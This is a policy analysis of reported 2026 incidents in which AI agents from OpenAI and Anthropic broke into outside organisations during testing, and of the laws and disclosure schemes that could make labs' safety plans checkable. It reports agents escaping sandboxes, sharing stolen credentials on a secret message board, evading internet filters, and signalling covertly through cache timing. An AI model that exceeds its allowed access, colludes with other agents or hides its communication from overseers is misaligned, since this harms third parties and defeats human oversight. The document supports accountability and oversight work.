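In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident". The agents in the incident ran without those safeguards. But in the technical report, published six days earlier, OpenAI had claimed only that the safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. Detection prevents an attack only if something then blocks the agent in time.

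OpenAI's first piece of evidence is that its cyber classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk answers in ExploitGym. That is probably true, but an ExploitGym task is a request to build an exploit, so with the classifiers on, many tasks might have ended before any agent had a reason to cheat. Customers can learn little from this evidence about an agent that goes astray during harmless work, which is how the trouble began. On May 8, an agent tried to get out through the package service because it could not open the Google Drive links in a spreadsheet task. Four days later, another agent left the first message on the board because it needed a file from a protein database.

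OpenAI also reports preliminary experiments with the instructions and software that customers' agents use in its coding product, Codex. This setup could cut the agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1 percent of its previous level. That large improvement may still not be enough. If half of all agents went out of bounds under test conditions, and the production setup made this 100 times rarer, about five agents in a run of 1,000 would still do it. Even that few could matter, because at Hugging Face a single agent found 14 working credentials and posted them for all the others.

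The third piece of evidence, a test of auto-review, is stronger. In auto-review, a second model checks risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI found that this check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it tested. A break-in takes many steps, so blocking one essential step may be enough to stop it. But OpenAI does not say how many transcripts it tested, and it recommends auto-review to customers without saying that all of them use it. Replaying old transcripts also can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, and these agents had spent days looking for ways around obstacles.

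Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's claim, but they say in a footnote that the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the attack's actions, which supports part of the claim.

OpenAI also says its newer monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning during training and testing, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but staff did receive alerts on June 27 and July 5. They let the tests continue after the first alert and resumed them two days after the second.

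An outside team could check the main claim in two stages. It could start by running the July version of the safeguards over the stored transcripts and checking whether the first action they would have blocked in each came before the agent left the test environment. The team should include the spreadsheet and protein tasks from May and a few hundred transcripts of ordinary work, because otherwise a classifier that flags everything would get a perfect score.

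In the second stage, the team would run the agents again with the safeguards on, in a sealed copy of the environment with a simulated internet. The agents would need the same impossible tasks and the same long working time. If none escaped in 3,000 independent runs, the rule of three would put the escape rate below 0.1 percent. But these agents share discoveries, so the team would also have to repeat the whole experiment several times and count each group of agents as one attempt. OpenAI would have to unlock the research model or accept results from a substitute.

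### The other incidents

Anthropic disclosed breaches by its models nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model got into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Mythos 5 made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

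ITPro says the Hugging Face revelations prompted a wave of admissions by developers. If so, outsiders learned much of what they know because one victim noticed an intruder and disclosed it publicly before knowing who was responsible.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI published its full report on Hugging Face 15 days before the Australian government learned about the agent on its portal. The 84-day delay doesn't show whether OpenAI was slow to find the activity or slow to report it. If OpenAI found out on September 9, its monitoring was poor but its disclosure was prompt, whereas if it found out in June, the government spent most of the summer unable to check its own systems. OpenAI could settle this by giving the date its staff first identified the activity, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

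There may be many more cases. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts the Hugging Face incident among 80 that showed a loss of control.

A company may also revise its first report of an incident. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI later updated its report to disclose limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach, who wrote it, does not consider such changes a failure of public reporting if companies date their corrections instead of making them silently. That seems right, because companies would have a reason to delay reporting if their first version had to be free of errors.

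### What kind of departure was each?

The Hugging Face incident mainly exposed a stage that the plan did not cover properly. On August 18, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all training and other work in which models used tools, and said it had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs. Eight days later, in the technical report, it said the focus had been on internal coding rather than research work. These descriptions do not quite match, and the difference matters because the May warning signs came from training runs. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools.

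Anthropic's breaches came from misconfigured controls, and somebody needed to check the network settings before each run. A better-written plan would not have helped much, since the developer already meant to keep its tests away from real organisations. The incidents at Irregular and in AISI's July runs raise another difficulty, because the developer may not control the network on which an outside tester runs its model. A plan that covers only the developer's own test environments would miss these incidents.

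OpenAI may have disclosed the Medicare case late, depending on when it found out. The same is true of the use of strangers' Hugging Face accounts in May. An internal team noticed some forbidden internet access around that time, but the technical report doesn't say whether the team knew about the accounts. The report also doesn't indicate that OpenAI told Hugging Face about the May activity at the time. If it had, Hugging Face could have looked for similar behaviour six weeks before the July break-in. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the break-in.

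Clearly broken promises are also hard to find, partly because the developers had promised so little about testing. A company can let its agents attack another company for three days without breaching a framework that barely covers the model involved. The clearest gap between words and practice concerns Sam Altman's promise to give assessors employee-like access, which is unrelated to these break-ins.

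### Pauses and withheld releases

Developers have also done more than their written plans clearly required. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until August 28, when it said new safety and security requirements were in place. It also estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

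When OpenAI slowed down Astra on August 7, it came closer to doing what its framework requires. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* says the steps followed OpenAI's rules for a model this capable. It also reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks.

Anthropic also paused some work, though it had presented itself as less in need of a pause. Axios reported on August 19 that, according to Anthropic, its guardrails prevent the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. If those weeks came before the post, some of Anthropic's work was on hold when it compared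 itself with OpenAI.

OpenAI's tightened controls soon failed. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on September 20, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the same pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Outsiders may therefore disagree about what caused a pause even when the company announces it publicly.

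OpenAI shelved its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

Outsiders can confirm only parts of these accounts:

| Step | What someone outside could confirm | What only the company's records would show |
|---|---|---|
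| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Very little, since OpenAI announced it after the fact | Which runs stopped, and for how long |
| The hold on OpenAI's largest run | Very little | When the run stopped and restarted, and whether it met the new requirements |
| The slowdown of Astra | That OpenAI told the government about it | The original release date, and which work continued |
| The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether a model of that name went on sale | The test results, and whether they were the real reason |
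| Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations | Whether it happened, because the outside testers would know | Whether the riskier training also stopped |

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered to the government its plan to delay Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The official's account confirms what OpenAI told the government, but doesn't establish how long the delay was or what work stopped.

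A company could get good publicity by announcing a pause when it had planned a break anyway, and its announcement alone can't rule this out. This is unlikely to explain all of OpenAI's pauses, because some followed embarrassing incidents and delayed a product. Records of what ran on the training computers could settle the question. METR's November agreement gives it monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. If that is the run OpenAI held back until August 28, METR may be able to see whether the new monitoring was in place when the run restarted.

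### What failures in testing show about the public product

The Hugging Face incident provides almost no evidence about how often a criminal could jailbreak the public version of Astra, or whether OpenAI's vetting of approved defenders works. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the cyber classifiers in that test, and no malicious user was trying to get past them. OpenAI says the incident had no effect on its customers' data.

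The incidents are more relevant to the danger of a model acting on its own. The early trouble began with ordinary tasks that happened to be impossible because a link or file couldn't be reached. Customers give agents tasks like that every day. A model trained to persist may look for another way in, and whether it goes too far depends on its training and the safeguards around it. Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests of this, but worse in AISI's.

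A plan for the public product depends on people who read alerts, recognise what they mean and have the authority to stop the activity. OpenAI's responders saw the message board two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue. The staff who handle customer alerts may be different people with better procedures, but OpenAI would need to show that.

The lack of comparable cases from the public product is only weakly reassuring, because such cases would be harder to trace. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still did not know which model had caused them. If a customer's agent broke into a company, the trail would probably lead to the customer's servers. The victim might never learn that an AI model was involved, and the developer might not know either if it had agreed not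 to keep that customer's data.

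## What must a lab disclose by law, and who can compel the rest?

A victim who can't trace a break-in has to rely on the developer to report it. Laws now require some developers to report serious incidents and publish parts of their deployment plans. These laws differ in which incidents qualify as serious, who can read the reports, and whether anyone can compel further disclosure.

### California's SB 53

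The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that violates its framework therefore violates the law, which is why the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of acting illegally in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

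| What a large developer must produce | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Reviewed at least yearly; material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Summary of a new model's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | The public | At or before release |
| Summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
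| Report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

OpenAI promises to publish framework changes within 30 days, which the law already requires. The reports that go to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't use that law to get them. From 2027, the Office will send the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary of incidents each year.

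SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the review before a release, but the developer only has to describe how it approaches each one. A sentence such as "we consult outside experts where appropriate" would arguably meet the requirement on outside assessors. No official has to approve the framework, so the law does little to make a vague plan specific.

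Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

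The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

How SB 53 applies to a cyber-capable model depends largely on its definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must involve the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It has no such condition for chemical or biological weapons, where expert-level help to a human is enough.

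If a gang directed Astra step by step through an attack that shut down a national payments network, the attack would appear to fall outside the cyber clause, however large the damage, because people supervised it. The clause might apply if the gang had given Astra one instruction and left it to work unsupervised. So California doesn't clearly require a developer to report on the parts of its plan that deal with human attackers, such as the misuse monitor and the vetting of approved defenders, though OpenAI publishes some of this anyway.

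The duty to report incidents is narrower still. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either in the Hugging Face case. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents' secret message board might qualify. The public can't request a copy of any report OpenAI filed about it, or easily tell whether OpenAI had to file one.

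SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer, test a model or demand documents. The Office reviews what it receives. An attorney general who wants more information has to use existing powers under other laws.

### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Commission has much stronger powers. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must evaluate and attack-test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and so to fall under these duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

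A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show compliance another way.

The safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess, including cyber offence. That risk includes help to human attackers, so it covers the gang that supervised its own attack.

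Signatories have to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time they release it. In the report, the developer must:

- justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, including its safety margins;
- describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- explain how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders had any influence on the decision.

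That is most of what OpenAI left out of its public account of the Astra decision. If OpenAI has followed the Code, officials in Brussels have an explanation that nobody else outside the company can read.

The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They must bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The evaluators' findings go to the AI Office, but the Code does not require anyone to publish them in full.

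A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days to report a death.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a developer to add safeguards, restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, equal to 600 of California's maximum penalties.

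The Act mainly concerns models that a company puts on the European market, so these powers may not apply to a research model that a few employees use in San Francisco. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on such a model. California's quarterly summaries cover internal use, but the office that receives them can't follow up with an inspection.

### New York, Illinois and rules for auditors

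New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles SB 53 but has a few stricter terms. A developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish yearly reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

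Neither the 72-hour deadline nor California's 15-day deadline limits how long a company can take to notice an incident. The 84-day delay in the Medicare case would meet both deadlines if OpenAI's staff discovered the activity on day 83.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but gives nobody the job of checking. An audit is the obvious way to check, and Illinois SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028. How much the audits reveal will depend on whether auditors can choose which records to read. If they see only what the company selects, several audits could miss a backlog like Fenwick's. The start date also matters, because by 2028 auditors will probably be examining models several generations newer than Astra.

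Two Californian measures concern auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models against safety standards, and developers of certified models would get a defence in some lawsuits. That would reward companies for being checked, but it would also give them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct to it. The register would let the public look up past complaints, but it wouldn't make auditors independent of the companies that pay them.

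### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

Federal testing of unreleased models depends on agreements with the developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has such agreements with major developers and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the institute's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not require public disclosure of the tests and did not include every frontier company.

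President Trump expanded the voluntary approach on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

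A developer can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. The government helps choose those partners, which gives it some influence over decisions that OpenAI makes alone in its own vetting. Nothing in the order may be read as creating a mandatory licence or requiring approval before release.

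Officials with early access and a classified benchmark could judge whether OpenAI had rated Astra's cyber abilities too low, which the public can't do. But the benchmark measures what a model can do, and the order doesn't require the government to assess the model's safeguards, check whether the company follows its plan, or publish any results.

The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Although participation is voluntary, a company may therefore reasonably suspect that refusing would have consequences.

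The White House Accord of September 2026 is looser, because no court can enforce it. Executives from Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are sensible promises, but a signatory that dropped its auditor would risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

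Federal agencies can still use their older powers. AFP cites a Washington Post report that the Federal Trade Commission has opened a broad investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, although its scope is unclear. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

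### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Reuters called it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out its two claims:

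- OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting its agents access other organisations' systems without permission.
- Its unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, a harm to a considerable number of people that outweighs the social value of the activity.

Neither claim comes directly under SB 53, though the Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that other laws forbid. Under the older laws, the state doesn't have to prove that the Hugging Face attack meets SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, and it can challenge a statement that misled the public even if OpenAI broke no commitment in its framework.

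In its complaint, the state mainly alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately removed safeguards during training and testing and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which the complaint's introduction does not name.

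OpenAI has acknowledged that it ran the July test without its cyber classifiers and that it had not monitored all of its training. The dispute will be over whether its earlier statements led the public to believe otherwise. OpenAI can argue that it had good reason to switch the classifiers off, but that wouldn't answer the charge that the test environment was insecure.

The complaint is less convincing on how OpenAI learned of its role in the attack. It says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI's technical report says the company's staff found the evidence and called Hugging Face. Either way, OpenAI learned of its role only after the break-in had ended.

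The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In his public statement, Bonta calls Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. International Business Times UK points out that the company reported these cases and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. The count might include an agent that got past an internal limit and then stopped.

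A list with dates, targets and consequences would show what the 80 cases were, but the state says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about them. Bonta opened his investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI for information. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. If this is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the disclosure framework OpenAI published on September 16, in which, according to Reuters, the company promised to err on the side of transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain.

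OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

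He has a point about the other labs, whose models also got into real systems. That may affect whether the lawsuit is fair, but it is not a defence to a claim that OpenAI's own statements were misleading. Outsiders can't judge the subpoena dispute without seeing the requests and replies. Companies often negotiate the scope of a subpoena, and some details of the incidents might help attackers.

The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named companies would together owe $400,000. If it counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement, the total could be far larger. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum, because a judge would then have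 to decide what safeguards are good enough.

The lawsuit could also make much more information public. Both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and some of that evidence usually comes out in filings or at trial. If the case settles early, most of it may stay private. Other states are also looking into OpenAI's conduct. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of state attorneys general says OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack, so the coalition may have the facts slightly wrong.

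### Employees who talk to outsiders

An employee who knows that the company isn't following its plan can save an investigator months of work. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing or silencing covered employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if the report is wrong, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe it.

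The protection applies only to "covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also applies only to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

Suppose Fenwick is big enough for SB 53 to apply and has put its 24-hour promise in its published framework. Fenwick could not lawfully fire an engineer on its incident team for telling the attorney general that reviewers are nine days behind. SB 53 would not protect her if she told METR or a newspaper instead. A salesman who overheard her and reported the delay himself would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

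Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, with monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

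Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. They said the decision to fire them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

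The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected the three of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to that person to disappear.

The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying he was told, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was actually fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denies leaking intellectual property. According to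 the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

The public evidence doesn't settle this. A leaker would probably use disappearing messages, but so would anyone careful about security. OpenAI has good reason to protect its designs, which rivals would pay a great deal to know. But the researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled, so they can't easily rebut the charge. OpenAI could give them the specifics privately without publishing any secrets.

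SB 53 would only partly protect the researchers. METR isn't on its list of protected recipients, so a company may be able to punish an employee for telling METR something the employee could safely tell the attorney general. The researchers' warnings to OpenAI managers might be protected if the researchers reasonably believed that the loss of monitoring posed a specific and substantial danger. A court would then have to decide whether those warnings contributed to the dismissals.

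Clear rules for staff could prevent some of these disputes. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic had by then announced "employee-like access" for METR staff and told its employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. An Anthropic employee talking to METR therefore at least knows not to discuss architecture. Anthropic also seems to have acted on its September pledge before OpenAI announced its November agreements, contrary to the report that OpenAI was first. The dismissed researchers fear that their former colleagues will now say less to outsiders, which would weaken the interviews that embedded assessors depend on.

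### Which questions each authority can answer

Of these authorities, only the Commission has clear legal power to investigate whether a company's plan is specific and sufficient, and whether the company carries it out.

| Instrument | Is the plan specific? | Does the company carry it out? | Is it sufficient? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Partly: it sets the subjects but not the level of detail | The attorney general can sue over a breach, but the act provides no inspections | No | The framework, a summary for each model and any redactions' stated reasons |
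| EU AI Act and Code | Yes | Yes, from documents and the Commission's own tests | Yes, and the Commission can order changes | Summaries, where the Code requires them |
| RAISE Act | Much like SB 53 | Much like SB 53, with a dedicated office | Mostly no | Developers' publications and the office's yearly reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Indirectly, if auditors object to vague terms | Yes, from 2028 | Depends on the scope of the audits | Depends on what auditors publish |
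| CAISI agreements | No | No | Partly, through tests of the model | Nothing guaranteed |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | Only whether the model is dangerous enough to need special care | Nothing guaranteed |
| White House Accord | No | An external auditor might, but nobody can enforce it | An external auditor might | Nothing guaranteed |
| California's lawsuit | A court can decide whether vague assurances misled people | Yes, as far as the claims require | Possibly, if a judge orders new safeguards | Filings, evidence at trial and any judgment |

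An authority that can compel answers to these questions still needs a reason to ask and staff who understand the models. It may also keep the answers confidential. The Commission could study OpenAI's full justification for releasing Astra, find it inadequate and get the company to change it without the public hearing about it. The claim that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times became public because a state with weaker powers than the Commission's went to court.

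## What disclosure would make a plan checkable without helping attackers?

Publishing every log, jailbreak and internal memo would make a developer's whole plan checkable, but it would also show criminals how to misuse the model and expose customers' conversations. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust in frontier developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A developer should therefore publish some evidence, share some only with a vetted assessor, and give some to a regulator.

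Publishing a number doesn't always let outsiders check it. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict the next part of a text, and said it wanted to contribute to a common measure of progress. According to TechCrunch, the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and nobody outside the company can verify them.

### What helps an attacker

The most useful test is whether a piece of information would change what an attacker does next. A working jailbreak would, as would an unpatched flaw or the exact score at which a classifier blocks an answer. An attacker who reads that "testers got past the safeguards in 4 percent of 2,000 attempts" learns that a way in exists, which OpenAI already admits, but still has to find it.

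Aggregate figures become more dangerous as they get more detailed. If the company broke down that 4 percent by technique and language, and one combination succeeded 60 percent of the time, attackers would know which to try first. The company can publish totals and figures for broad categories such as cyber and biology, and share the breakdown by technique only with an assessor.

A bad overall figure could still attract attackers. If a company announced that its monitor caught only 30 percent of misuse, some criminals might decide to try misusing the model. But customers and likely victims also need that figure, and a company that knows it must publish it has a good reason to improve it before launch.

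Developers can also publish weaknesses once they have fixed them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's red-teaming agents escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them and found a way to signal to one another by timing a processor's cache. OpenAI disclosed and fixed flaws in several virtual machines and added monitoring for this kind of collaboration.

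Security researchers often give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The same limit would be reasonable for most safeguard failures. If a company can't fix a jailbreak in that time, it can publish the date of discovery and the severity but leave out the prompt.

### Who should see what

The table proposes the least evidence that would let someone outside the company confirm or refute each kind of claim.

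| Claim | The public | A vetted assessor | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The result that would put a model over the threshold, set before testing; scores, attempts and test conditions | Full transcripts and the chance to rerun a sample | Unpatched flaws in critical systems |
| Strength of safeguards | Success rate and number of attempts against the production configuration, with date and version | The jailbreaks that worked, and time to try new ones | Serious jailbreaks still open after 90 days |
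| Monitoring coverage | Share of traffic covered on each interface, detection rate and delay | A random sample of logs and the results of planted cases | The assessor's unredacted report |
| Access control | Applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals for each tier; confirmed misuse by cause | A random sample of application files, including refusals | Names of customers with the least restricted models |
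| Response to incidents | Number by severity; for serious ones, the dates they began, staff noticed, staff stopped them and victims heard | Every high-priority alert, including those that staff dismissed | Victims' names and the technical evidence |
| Decision to release | Who decided, when, by what standard, and the estimated remaining risk | The full safety argument and any internal objections | The same records, with power to demand more |

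The assessor needs the actual jailbreaks because a company can block one wording and leave the weakness in place. She has to try variations to find out whether the weakness remains. A leak of the jailbreaks would help attackers, so she should work on the company's machines and take away only her results.

Publishing how many access requests a lab refuses would help criminals very little, but publishing detailed admission rules could help them a lot. If OpenAI announced that it accepted anyone with a two-year-old account on a code-sharing site, criminals would buy old accounts. The assessor can instead read the rules and check a sample of decisions against them. Staff can hide most applicants' names, but the assessor would need to see a few complete files to judge the identity checks.

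The entry on incidents goes beyond what developers now publish. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour and released six reports. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI cautioned that the reports describe individual cases and don't show how often misalignment occurs. Without a total, readers can't tell whether the six reports cover most cases or a small fraction of them.

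Letting the company make the selection is also a problem. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Company officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Business Times. OpenAI later said that the episode didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may be a fair judgment, but an assessor who reads the dismissed alerts could check whether OpenAI applies the same standard to embarrassing cases.

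The decision to release is the hardest part to disclose, because employees may stop writing down their doubts if they expect them to be published. An assessor should therefore read the objections and tell the public whether the company's stated reasons match its records, without naming anyone. The public should at least learn which bodies took part in the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so a reader can't tell whether the group reviewed any particular one.

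None of these entries requires a developer to reveal how it builds its models. An assessor could confirm or refute all six kinds of claim without seeing model architectures, which Anthropic withholds from METR.

### Does monitoring cover all tool-using use?

OpenAI has described the coverage of its misalignment monitoring in several ways. In August, it said it required monitoring for all Astra inference with tools. In its September launch post, it claimed to monitor "all tool-using inference" in external deployment, though other documents listed exceptions. *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, an October news agency report in The Tribune, mentioned "selected external deployments". By November 18, OpenAI was claiming to monitor "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments that use tools.

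These statements could all be true, because they concern different models and dates. But an assessor can't test four claims at once, so the company has to commit to one. It might say, "Whenever a customer's request lets GPT-6 Astra use a tool, the monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop the task." This wording specifies the model, the users and the meaning of "covers".

The company would then publish how much traffic each interface carries. The percentages below are invented, while the gaps follow OpenAI's documentation.

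| Interface | Share of tool-using requests | Does the monitor read them? | Can it stop the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | 55% | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, linked requests | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, stateless requests | 18% | Yes | No |
| Chat Completions | 2% | No | No |

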